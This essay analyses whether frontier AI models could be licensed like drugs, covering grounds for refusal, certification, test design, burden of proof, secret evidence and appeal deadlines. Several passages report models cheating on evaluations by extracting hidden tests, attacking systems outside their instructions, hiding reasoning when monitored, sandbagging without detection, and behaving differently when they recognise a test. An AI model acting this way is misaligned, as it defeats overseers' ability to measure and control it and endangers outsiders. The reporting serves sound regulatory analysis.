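The table pairs each of the drug grounds, except missing patent information, with a possible ground for AI.

| Ground for refusing a drug | Possible ground for refusing a model | Could evidence settle it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safety tests | The developer skipped a required test | Yes, if the regulator names the tests in advance |
| Results show danger, or fail to show safety | The same | Sometimes for danger, rarely for safety |
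| Inadequate manufacturing controls | Poor protection of the weights against theft | Largely |
| Too little information about safety | The same | Yes, but the ground might apply to every model |
| No substantial evidence of effectiveness | The safeguards do not work as the developer claims | Partly |
| False or misleading labelling | False or misleading safety documentation | Usually |

The grounds that carry over best concern the developer's conduct. Officials can check whether a company ran a required test and reported the result honestly, even if nobody knows how dangerous the model is. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, for example, it said that Astra had never gone beyond its authorized target in a test where the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security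 company Socket, objects that the announcement left out less favourable findings from independent evaluators. In their simulations, Astra created fake identities and tried to attack people who maintain open-source software. OpenAI did include these findings in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. A judge could compare the announcement with the system card and decide whether the omission was misleading, much as in a dispute over a drug label.

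Security replaces manufacturing as a ground for refusal because a developer can copy a model exactly, whereas a drug factory may produce tablets of varying strength. The danger is that someone could steal the weights and run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Certified Safe* suggests rating data centres by the attackers they could withstand, from a moderately skilled group to a state's cyber forces. Inspectors could test this by trying to break in. But the paper also cites research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that even large investments might not keep out the best-resourced states. The law would therefore have to specify a level of protection, because requiring protection against every attacker would give officials a ground for refusing every model.

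Effectiveness is the hardest ground to transfer from drugs to AI. A drug company has to show that its drug has a particular effect on a particular disease, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses, such as writing software and translating contracts. There is also less need for proof, because users can often see whether a program runs, while a patient who recovers cannot tell whether the drug was responsible. A narrower effectiveness requirement would still be useful. For example, if a developer relies on a filter to block requests for help with hacking, testers can send the same requests with the filter on and off and compare the results.

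Dropping effectiveness would, however, make it harder to decide whether a model's harms justify refusing it. The FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits, but without an intended use, an official has no obvious benefit to weigh against a model's harms. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

Insufficient information, by contrast, would be too easy to cite as a ground for refusal. Specialists admit that they cannot foresee everything a frontier model might do, so officials could always say they knew too little. The law could limit this ground to information that an available test would supply and that the regulator had asked for before the developer applied.

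### Defining the product and the harm

Officials would still most want to know whether a model is dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell identify the conditions that let the FDA answer this question for drugs, and they doubt that AI meets those conditions yet.

The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same identifiable molecule. But an AI model can change after its developer has tested it. Customers may fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or connect it to software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Either step can change what the model can do. A regulator might know the original model well without ever seeing the modified one, and might learn little about one version from an accident involving another.

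The harms of AI are also less familiar than those of drugs. Researchers have measured drug-induced liver damage for decades, so they know what to look for and can estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with two kinds of ignorance. The first, described by the economist Frank Knight, is when people can list the possible events but not their probabilities. With AI, they may be unable even to complete the list. The second is that regulators may assume nothing worse can happen than what has happened before. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, officials ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

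A closed list of grounds could fail in the same way, since it would omit a danger that nobody had imagined. But an open-ended ground would let an official refuse a model because of an imagined disaster. In an early draft of the argument, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) suggests that devising scenarios may matter at least as much as assigning probabilities to them. This is good advice for designing tests, but a scenario alone is a poor legal ground because a developer cannot disprove it. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a horrific imagined outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive response.

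Two of their objections are that a refusal might not prevent harm, even if officials could prove the ground for it. First, the refusal could come too late. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but a thief could take a model as soon as the developer had trained it. Second, harm from AI can spread across borders. If a laboratory in a country with weaker rules released a similar model, an American refusal might keep the product from American customers without protecting them from its effects.

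Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and at first officials could act only against drugs already on sale. Lighter rules for AI, such as duties to report incidents, could likewise show regulators what to measure. Carpenter and Ezell also recognise that, under this gradual approach, the worst harms could come before regulators have learned enough. For a drafter, their most important objection is probably the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, because Congress can define the regulated product, however imperfectly, but cannot create a reliable test by passing a law.

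### A checklist for each model

*Certified Safe* tries to meet several of these objections by having the regulator and developer agree, before anyone knows the results, on what a particular model must do. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration with authority over models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Before training, the developer would describe the model, show that its data centre was secure and predict how capable the model would be at several points during training. If the model proved much more capable than predicted, the agency could demand stronger protection or pause the training. This addresses the danger that arises before release. It also gives developers a reason to predict accurately, because an overestimate would mean paying for unnecessary security and an underestimate could stop the project.

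During training, the agency would write a "certification basis", a list of requirements for that model and its planned use. The developer would write a plan of experiments to show that the model met each requirement. Aircraft makers already work this way. One aviation rule requires a plane's emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing.

Under the scheme, each requirement should be as specific as possible and have a test that seldom passes an unsafe model or fails a safe one. Together, the requirements should cover enough that a model that met them all would be ready for release. The agency would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without revealing in advance which ones. Like the FDA's written agreements on trial design, the certification basis would commit the regulator to a standard before it knew who would benefit.

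The scheme also accounts for products that change. A certificate would cover one model under stated conditions of release. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could alter it and repeat a large, representative sample of the tests, or keep it unchanged and narrow the release, much as a drug company can propose a label for fewer patients. If the developer adjusted the model after release, the agency could ask for some tests again, usually while the model stayed in service. But the certificate would not cover products that other companies build with the model, so a customer's modifications could still go unexamined.

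On uncertainty, *Certified Safe* replies that regulators might not need precise probabilities. They could require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or collect data by running models in a protected test environment. The first option might satisfy an engineer, but it gives less protection to a developer facing a refusal. Courts allow agencies discretion when a statute uses a word such as "reasonable", so officials would decide much of what the ground meant.

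*Certified Safe* grades the difficulties of its scheme as shallow, blurry or deep. It rates tracking the few developers that can afford to train a frontier model as shallow, but it rates writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets them as deep. The 10^26 threshold is another deep problem. According to a projection the paper cites, the cost of a model with the capabilities that the threshold implied would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028, so a fixed number would soon cover the wrong models. The paper therefore offers a workable procedure for agreeing on tests but concedes that many of the tests do not exist.

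### What testers could measure in 2026

Two years later, testers had much more experience, and the models had become harder to measure. In June, METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates frontier models, gave three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). The term does not refer to how long the model can run.

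METR's estimates differed because Sol often cheated. It sometimes submitted partial answers to reveal hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
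| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The three figures range from about a day and a half of human work to nearly seven weeks. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement, partly because its tests contain few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

Suppose a law had allowed officials to refuse any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Under METR's standard method, the whole range would have been below that limit, while counting the cheating as success would have put Sol far above it. There is a case for the standard method because a model that looks up the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But a regulator worried about hacking might prefer to count the cheating, since it shows that the model can get around a barrier. The law or the regulator would have to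 choose a scoring rule before the test, just as the FDA expects a company to choose its statistical analysis before it sees the results of a trial.

METR's estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also had a wide range. It put the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR still concluded that the model posed little additional risk, because even the top of the range was low enough. An imprecise measurement can therefore settle a legal question if the result is far from the limit. But METR did that work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. A regulator could hardly use such a report against a developer unless the law gave testers access and let them write without the developer's approval.

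Experts also disagree about which tests matter. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the model's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

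OpenAI's own results rank the two models the other way round. Besides the test in which Astra never left its authorized target, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both sets of results could be right. The British figures count completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it attempts. Results also depend on the model's configuration. MindStudio, a software vendor summarising Astra's system card, reports 60 unauthorized actions in 499 runs (12%) for one configuration and 2 in 500 (0.4%) for a later one. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so a regulator would have to decide which configuration to judge before worrying much about sample size.

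Substantial-evidence review is lenient, so in court this disagreement would favour the official who made the decision. The official could cite the British tests to refuse Astra or OpenAI's tests to approve it, and a court might uphold either decision. The ground would leave the official much less discretion if it named the test and the configuration.

Tests of raw capability are easier to use. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, describes tasks in which a model must achieve a verifiable goal against real software and hardware. Astra did much better than the earlier model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any from the hardest group. A model that breaks into a system has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or another tool. Officials can therefore prove that a model has a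 dangerous ability more easily than a developer can prove that it lacks one.

### When a model recognises the test

A drug affects a patient's liver the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a model may behave differently if its input suggests that someone is testing it. OpenAI acknowledges that this "evaluation awareness" limits what its own alignment results can show, since a model might follow its instructions during a test but not in real use.

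A model that did this would resemble the cars in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which *Certified Safe* cites as a warning that companies may deceive regulators. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. The company intended the deception, and an employee eventually revealed it. A model could develop the same pattern in training without anyone at the company intending it, so honest staff and stiff penalties might not expose it.

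Testers can look for signs of it in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, but that method has limits. According to MindStudio, Astra wrote less about what it was doing when researchers told it that another AI was monitoring its reasoning, and it carried out some successful attacks without writing any reasoning. When researchers asked the model to perform badly on purpose and hide the fact, monitoring systems rarely caught it. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

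An example with invented numbers shows how much a finding of safety could be weakened if models can recognise a test. Suppose that one model in ten would behave dangerously in use, and that a test catches 90% of those. After a clean result, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1%. But suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. The test then catches only 45% of the dangerous models, and the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result is nearly 6%. Repeating the test would not catch the models that recognise it, because they would pass every time.

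This problem also affects findings of danger, though less. In July the UK AISI reported on 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. It had given them real internet access and switched off the classifiers to see what they could do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The researchers weren't sure how far the models had treated the situation as fictional. According to OpenAI, the institute also hadn't told the models explicitly how they could use the internet.

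A developer could therefore argue that its model had misread a game or a vague instruction. This objection is reasonable against a claim about the model's tendencies, but weak against a ground for refusal based on what the model can do. It is even weaker when the outsiders are real.

### Two burdens and two kinds of mistake

When tests are so inconclusive, many decisions depend on who has the burden of proof. If a developer must prove that its model is safe, officials can refuse any model for which the evidence is inconclusive. For now that could be nearly every frontier model, so a list of grounds would hardly restrain officials. If the government must prove danger, as it would for an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, most models would reach the market, including some that are dangerous.

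The right burden of proof depends partly on how much people would lose from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm if it is dangerous and the government allows it, and *B* the benefit people lose if it is safe and the government holds it back. Refusal has the lower expected loss when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). To use invented figures, if holding back a safe model would cost $2 billion and allowing a dangerous one would cost $100 billion, officials should refuse the model once the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. If the two costs were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

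In the earlier example, a model that passed the test had a 1% chance of being dangerous if models didn't recognise the test, and a nearly 6% chance if half of the dangerous ones did. If the threshold for refusal were 2%, two careful officials could agree on the threshold and the test results but still disagree about whether to refuse the model, because they held different views on how many dangerous models recognise the test, which the test couldn't measure.

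Opponents of licensing think people systematically underestimate the harm caused by delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written after Kevin Hassett suggested that models should be proven safe like drugs, opens with the example of beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay attributes thousands of deaths a year to delays with such drugs. It argues that officials become too cautious because they are blamed when an approved drug hurts someone but not when people die waiting for one.

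According to the essay, delays would do more damage in AI than in medicine. A delayed drug harms patients with one disease, but a delayed model could hold back medical diagnosis, drug discovery and computer security at the same time. Models may also be out of date within 10 to 15 months, so a year-long review could use up most of a model's useful life. Start-ups and university laboratories often couldn't wait that long, though large companies could.

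The claim about officials' incentives is the strongest part of this argument, and it doesn't depend on the essay's unsourced death tolls. It is a good reason to be careful about putting the burden of proof on developers, since officials who already lean towards refusal would then win every close case.

The comparison with drugs is less convincing on the length of the delay. The essay cites 10 to 15 years to develop a drug, but that period runs from discovery to registration, and the FDA's review takes up only about a year of it. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of approval regulation comes from the required experiments, not from the agency's decision. Some of those experiments are worth their cost, because most drugs that enter trials never prove good enough to sell. AI tests also take far less time than trials in which researchers must wait for patients to get better or worse.

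While officials review a new model, people can usually go on using the previous one. The loss from the delay is therefore the difference between the two models, which may be small for someone who wants a letter translated but could be large for a hospital under attack by criminals who already have a better model. Officials can end a delay that turns out to be unnecessary, whereas a company might be unable to undo the harm from releasing an unsafe model. This favours caution about the gravest risks, but only where there is some evidence of them, since otherwise it would justify refusing every model.

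A regulator could approve a model on condition that the developer continued to test it. The condition would need a deadline, and the approval would have to lapse if the developer missed it, because the FDA's experience with such conditions is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

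### An invented case

A worked example shows how these choices interact. The developer, the model, the limits and all the results are invented. A law lets officials refuse a model on any of three grounds:

1. the model completes more than 10% of the attacks in a published set of simulated company networks;
2. it attacks a system outside its instructions in more than 2% of runs;
3. a government team manages to copy its weights within 30 days, or the developer won't let the team try.

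A developer applies to release a model called Heron. Testers run it 400 times with its safeguards off and 400 times with them on. The brackets give 95% ranges, which allow for chance in a sample of that size.

| Ground | Limit | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks | 10% | 60 runs, 15% (11.8–18.8%) | 32 runs, 8% (5.7–11.1%) |
| Attacks outside instructions | 2% | 12 runs, 3% (1.7–5.2%) | 1 run, 0.25% (0.04–1.4%) |
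| Weights copied | Any copy | No | No |

The whole range has to lie below the limit if the developer bears the burden of proof, and above it if the government does.

| Results used | Developer must prove safety | Government must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Refuse: neither attack figure is clearly below its limit | Refuse: completed attacks are clearly above 10% |
| Safeguards on | Refuse: completed attacks might exceed 10% | Approve: neither figure is clearly above its limit |

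Heron gets approval in one case out of four. With Heron's safeguards on, the same 32 successful attacks lead to refusal under one burden and approval under the other. The developer could resolve that doubt by paying for more runs. If the rate stayed at 8% over 1,000 runs, the range would narrow to 6.5% to 9.8%, and Heron would pass under either burden.

The choice between the results with safeguards on and those with safeguards off depends on how the developer plans to release the model, so more runs can't settle it. *Certified Safe* proposes that testers use the methods people would have in the planned setting. If customers can reach Heron only through the developer's servers, the results with safeguards on are the natural starting point. OpenAI, for example, relies on several layers of protection around its models, including trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. If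 the developer plans to publish the weights, users could remove such protections, so officials should look at the results with safeguards off. A jailbreak would have a similar effect, because the results with safeguards on would no longer reflect what an attacker could do. The government and Anthropic disagreed about this in the dispute over Fable 5.

Evidence can settle the security ground because it depends on the result of a test, not on whether the weights are secure, which nobody could prove. The result might be wrong, since a team that would succeed half the time could still fail on its only attempt. But a developer would know what it had to do, and a court could tell whether the regulator had followed the law. Congress could draft the other grounds in the same way, by naming a test and a limit, as long as the regulator could replace a test that had become too easy or that models had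 begun to detect.

The scoring rule could still change the result. Suppose the testers had counted as failures another 22 runs in which Heron, with its safeguards on, broke into the target only by finding the password in the test's own files. Counting those runs as successes would raise the rate of completed attacks to 13.5%, with a range from 10.5% to 17.2%. The government could then prove its case, and Heron would lose its only approval. If the regulator hadn't decided how to score such runs before testing began, it could pick the rule that produced the result it wanted.

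## Can reasons be given and published when the danger is secret?

Unlike an FDA letter explaining that a drug damaged patients' livers, a letter explaining why officials refused an AI model can help people cause harm. If officials write that the model can break into a certain kind of control system, or that its filter misses requests phrased in a certain way, they tell attackers what to try. The risk is greatest when people already use a product with the same weakness. Outsiders can't attack a model that officials refused before release, but an older model from the same developer may share its safeguards.

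The export controls of June 2026 raised this problem because publishing the jailbreak that officials cited could have spread it. But Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave only one reason, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Disclosing that reason would not have helped an attacker, so the government could probably have published most of the letter safely.

### Three kinds of secret

An AI regulator's reasons may contain trade secrets, hazardous technical detail or classified intelligence. How the regulator should handle a secret depends on its kind and on who will read the reasons.

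| Secret | Example | Developer | Court | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | How the developer trained the model | Already knows it | Can read it under seal | Should not see it |
| Hazardous detail | A request that gets past a filter | Needs it to repair the fault | Needs enough to check the finding | Should wait until the danger has passed |
| Classified intelligence | A spy's report that hackers want the model | Usually cannot see it | Can read it under security rules | Cannot see it |

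The need to keep trade secrets and hazardous details from the public doesn't by itself justify keeping them from the developer. Officials seldom have a good reason to do that, because the developer owns the trade secrets and needs the details to fix the flaw. But if officials compare a model with a rival's, their evidence may include the rival's trade secrets, and they may hesitate to send hazardous details to a company that was recently hacked.

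Tests can be secret too. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the administration wants to use the classified cyber tests in Trump's June order to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials have reasons to keep such tests secret, since the tasks may be hazardous and developers could train their models on published questions. But if a future law let officials refuse a model because of its score, a developer could be refused without seeing the questions or how the answers were marked. Officials could reduce this unfairness by publishing the score limit, the scoring rule and some harmless practice tasks.

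### Ways to disclose part of a decision

The simplest method is redaction, which means publishing the decision with the dangerous passages blacked out. The FDA redacts the letters it releases. Readers can see where something is missing but can't tell whether it was dangerous or merely embarrassing, so a law can require officials to justify each gap. But a detailed justification can reveal what the redaction hides.

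Somebody also has to compare the published version with the full one. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, provides for this when a developer redacts one of its safety reports. The developer would have to justify the redaction, keep the missing text for at least five years and send the Under Secretary for AI Security a complete copy. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to justify redactions in emergency orders, but the bill doesn't require anyone to check them, though the congressional committees that receive the orders could.

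Officials can instead write an unclassified summary that describes the same facts without revealing the secrets. A summary is easier to read than a heavily redacted document, and it can give the developer something to answer. But the officials who write it also want to win the case, so they may leave out doubts about their evidence. The summary may also be too vague to use. A warning that foreign intelligence services might misuse its model gives a developer much less to investigate than a statement that its filter failed in 45 tests.

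A classified annex puts the secret material in a separate document so that the rest can circulate freely. The FRONTIER Act would require notices to Congress to be unclassified as far as practicable, but would let the Secretary attach a classified annex. The annex would go to the two commerce committees and the two judiciary committees, none of which specialises in intelligence. Their members could question officials in private, but they couldn't tell the developer what they had read. An official who found the unclassified part hard to write might also move the real reasons into the annex.

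A judge can read the secret material alone (inspection *in camera*) and check that the evidence exists, that it supports the decision and that the redactions are honest. But only the government is there to explain the material. A judge who reads that a model "enabled" an attack may not think to ask whether the same attack works without the model, which is the first thing an engineer at the developer would ask. An independent expert working for the court could partly make up for the developer's absence.

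Lawyers with security clearances could argue the developer's side, but they are not allowed to share classified evidence with their client. This is a serious handicap in a technical dispute, because the people who built the model are the best able to spot an error. The developer could seek clearances for a few engineers, but the government decides who gets one, and the process may take longer than the restriction lasts.

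Hazardous details are best published after a delay, because a flaw usually stops being dangerous once every affected developer has fixed it. The FRONTIER Act delays publication for models that a developer releases only to confidential customers for security reasons. The developer sends its safety report to the Under Secretary at once and publishes it when the model is first released to anyone else. A delay that ends only when a particular event happens may never end, so a law should also set a date on which officials must publish or justify a further delay. The bill has no such rule for provisional emergency orders, so the reasons for an order that lapsed might never become public.

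### The wind farms that Ralls had to sell

American courts have dealt with similar problems in cases about foreign ownership. In March 2012 Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. Three of the sites were within seven miles of airspace that the US Navy restricts for training and bombing, and the fourth was inside it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of senior officials who review foreign takeovers, questioned Ralls, heard its presentation, and then ordered it to stop building and stay off the sites. In September the president ordered Ralls to sell the companies within 90 days.

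Neither the committee nor the president told Ralls what evidence they had relied on. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, Judge Henderson (2014) held for the federal appeals court in Washington that this violated the company's constitutional right to due process. The government had to tell Ralls what it intended to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the president prohibited the purchase. It did not have to disclose classified evidence. Ralls was entitled to this process even though the judges weren't sure its answer would have changed the president's mind.

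The government argued that Ralls had already had a chance to make its case. Henderson replied that the company couldn't address officials' concerns without knowing what they were. Ralls said, for example, that there were dozens or even hundreds of foreign-made and foreign-owned turbines in or near the same restricted airspace. That might have been a strong answer to worries about the turbines, but a weak one to worries about Ralls' owners. Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 has the same problem. It responds to the jailbreak that officials described verbally, but not to a fear about foreign spies.

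The ruling was the first time a federal court had considered how due process applies to CFIUS reviews, according to Wakeman's *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (2014). Until then, the government typically shared no information, classified or unclassified, about the basis for its decisions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek*.

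Still, a company may learn little if the decisive facts are in the classified part of the file. The government's lawyer told the judges only after they asked that officials had relied on both classified and unclassified evidence. Late in the case, the lawyer also suggested that executive privilege, which protects some confidential communications within the executive branch, might cover part of the unclassified material. The court left that question to the trial judge.

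An AI developer could use *Ralls* to demand test results, logs and other unclassified evidence about its model. There might be a lot of this evidence, because much of the evidence about AI comes from companies, as the Amazon researcher's findings did in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed assessors who examine the largest developers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill exempts the assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the developer could see evidence that the public couldn't.

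But Ralls already owned the wind farms, and the court protected that property. A developer waiting for its first approval might have a weaker constitutional claim to see the evidence, so an approval law should expressly grant access. The FRONTIER Act would entitle developers to see "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified material, although the bill protects such material elsewhere. A developer could argue that the omission was deliberate, while the Secretary could reply that other laws on classified information still apply. Congress could prevent that dispute by specifying what happens when the Secretary relies on information the developer may not see.

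### The classified filings about TikTok

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government defended the law in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024) and with classified material that TikTok's lawyers couldn't read. TikTok's *Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) later called the classified material "significant ex parte submissions", meaning filings that only one side and the judges see.

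In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), TikTok tried to stop the government from using the classified evidence. As an alternative, it proposed that the court appoint a special master, an independent person who could reduce the unfairness to TikTok, according to Lawfare. The D.C. Circuit judges upheld the law on the public filings alone and said they therefore had no need to consider a special master. They accepted the classified material into the court's files but said they didn't rely on it.

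The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* in January 2025, also without relying on the classified evidence. Justice Gorsuch welcomed that choice, writing that secret evidence raised "obvious constitutional concerns". He thought there might be some way to let the other side answer it. Bloomberg Law's *Gorsuch in TikTok Opinion Calls for Action on Secret Evidence* reports that he called on Congress or the committee that drafts federal court rules to address the question. Neither court decided whether judges may uphold a restriction based on evidence the company can't see.

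The government could win on the public record because the judges deferred to predictions about national security. According to TikTok, the government had admitted that it had no evidence of China manipulating what Americans saw on the app or misusing their data. The U.S. Supreme Court decided it was enough that Congress had reasonably inferred that China might use the app to collect data. The D.C. Circuit had also relied on an unclassified record in an earlier case, when it let the Federal Communications Commission revoke China Telecom's American subsidiary's authorisation to run communications lines. The court said the agency didn't have to wait for harm to occur.

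This is only partly reassuring for an AI developer. The government has good reason to build a case it can show in public, since a court may refuse to rely on secret evidence. But even a developer that can read the whole case may be unable to disprove the government's prediction, especially if judges defer to it.

TikTok's position also differed from Anthropic's. TikTok faced an act of Congress, and in 2021 and 2022 it had held at least 14 meetings or calls with officials and made nine written presentations, so it knew what worried them. A court would have less reason to defer to one official who restricted a model three days after its launch, though judges tend to be cautious whenever the government invokes national security.

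### One refusal in three versions

An invented case shows how officials could divide up their reasons. Suppose a law bars any model that completes more than 10% of attacks on simulated company networks. A developer applies to release a model called Osprey. With its safeguards on, Osprey completes 54 of 300 attempted attacks, or 18% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 22.7%). In 45 of the 54, the testers got past the safeguards through the same fault in a filter. An older model that customers already use has the same filter. The regulator also holds a classified report that a foreign group is trying to defeat that filter.

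The developer receives this letter:

> We refuse Osprey because it completed 54 of 300 attacks (18%), and the limit is 10%. Your request filter failed in 45 of those 54. Annex A describes the fault and contains the full test logs. Your older model has the same fault, which you should repair now. We will test Osprey again within 14 days of receiving a corrected version. We also hold classified material, but our decision does not rely on it.

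If the developer appeals, the court receives the same letter and logs, with a sealed addition:

> Annex B contains a classified report about a foreign group that is trying to defeat the filter. We withheld the report from the developer to protect its source. We refused Osprey solely because of the test result. We ask the court to check that claim and to approve the redactions in the public version.

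The public version is shorter:

> We refuse Osprey because, with its safeguards on, it completed 18% of the attacks in our simulated networks, and the limit is 10%. We have told the developer how to apply again. We have removed a description of how the safeguards failed, because it could help attackers. We will publish it within 90 days or ask the court for more time.

| Version | What it keeps | What it loses |
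|---|---|---|
| Developer | The result, the fault and the way to correct it | The intelligence report |
| Court | Everything | A developer able to answer the intelligence report |
| Public | The ground, the limit, the result and a date for more | The fault, and the fact that it caused most of the successful attacks |

The public version is somewhat misleading. If those 45 attempts had failed, Osprey would have completed only nine attacks, or 3%, and would have passed easily. A reader who sees only the 18% might think the developer has to rebuild the model, when it may only have to repair a filter. But if the regulator published the breakdown, attackers would learn that one fault defeats most of the protection. The regulator also has to be careful when explaining why it removed the passage. If it wrote that the fault affects a product in use, attackers would know to try the older model.

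Other developers learn the limit from the public version, but they don't learn that they should check their own filters. The regulator could warn them privately if it didn't reveal Osprey's trade secrets.

This division works because the test result is enough to justify the refusal. Suppose the filter had worked and Osprey had completed only 3% of the attacks, but officials refused it because of the classified report. The developer would receive a letter without the real reason, and only the judge could examine that reason, with help only from the government's side. A law could prevent this by requiring every refusal to be based on evidence that the developer has seen. But intelligence may sometimes be the only warning of a grave danger, such as a plan to steal a model's weights. For those cases, a short-term emergency order, with a security-cleared lawyer arguing for the developer, would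 be a better compromise than a permanent refusal on secret grounds.

### Do private reasons restrain officials?

Written reasons are less useful if the public can't read them. Other developers can't learn from them what the regulator expects, and outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies equally. Officials can also give the company one explanation and reporters another, as happened in June 2026.

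The FDA's experience suggests that giving reasons keeps much of its benefit even when the reasons aren't published. When the agency's letters were confidential, companies still learned from them what to fix, and Vanda used its letter to prepare the answer that later helped it in court. An official also has to write carefully when a well-informed opponent will read the letter and a judge may read it too, even if no journalist ever sees it.

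Private reasons restrain officials when the developer gets enough detail to find a mistake and can take it to someone who can overturn the decision. The letter Anthropic received in June gave it little detail to answer. There was no review by other departments and only limited review in court, so few people outside the Commerce Department could make Lutnick defend his reasons.

Reasons given only to the refused company don't help the next developer. If two companies receive confidential refusals, neither can tell whether the regulator applied the same limit to both, and a judge who hears one company's appeal may never see the other's file. The public can't rely on companies to disclose the reasons either, since drug companies' press releases left out most of the FDA's reasons for refusal.

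Published totals could provide some of the information that secrecy keeps out of individual decisions. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual report to Congress and the president with anonymised, aggregated information about serious safety incidents. Congress could ask for similar figures on refusals, including how often officials used each ground, how often they relied on classified evidence and how often a judge rejected a redaction. But so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one a figure described. To prevent this, the regulator might have to combine several years of decisions before publishing totals, and by then the figures could be too old to help companies with their next applications.

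## How fast must an appeal be, and what does the US Constitution require?

A drug company that wins a slow appeal can usually still sell its drug for years, but a frontier model may lose its advantage within weeks. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research organization that tracks AI progress, the median model to lead its capability index has held first place for about seven weeks. An eight-week suspension might therefore make a developer miss the whole period in which it could offer the best model available, though the model wouldn't be worthless, since models go on earning money after a rival overtakes them.

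Customers lose time as well. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June export controls, is an American company whose software developers work in Canada. The company said in its complaint, quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026), that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact".

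### The FRONTIER Act, day by day

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets deadlines for both the Secretary of Commerce and the developer. The table assumes that each side uses all the time it has.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
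| 45 | The provisional order lapses, or a final order replaces it and the developer can sue on ordinary grounds |
| 55 | Last day for the court to set a schedule, if the developer sued on day 45 |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 225 | A first full renewal ends |

A typical lead lasts seven weeks, or 49 days. If a model had just taken the lead when the order arrived, only four of those days would remain by the time the developer could ask a court whether the order was arbitrary. The court would have to act quickly, but the bill sets no deadline for its ruling. By day 135, the model would have been off the market for nearly three times as long as a typical lead.

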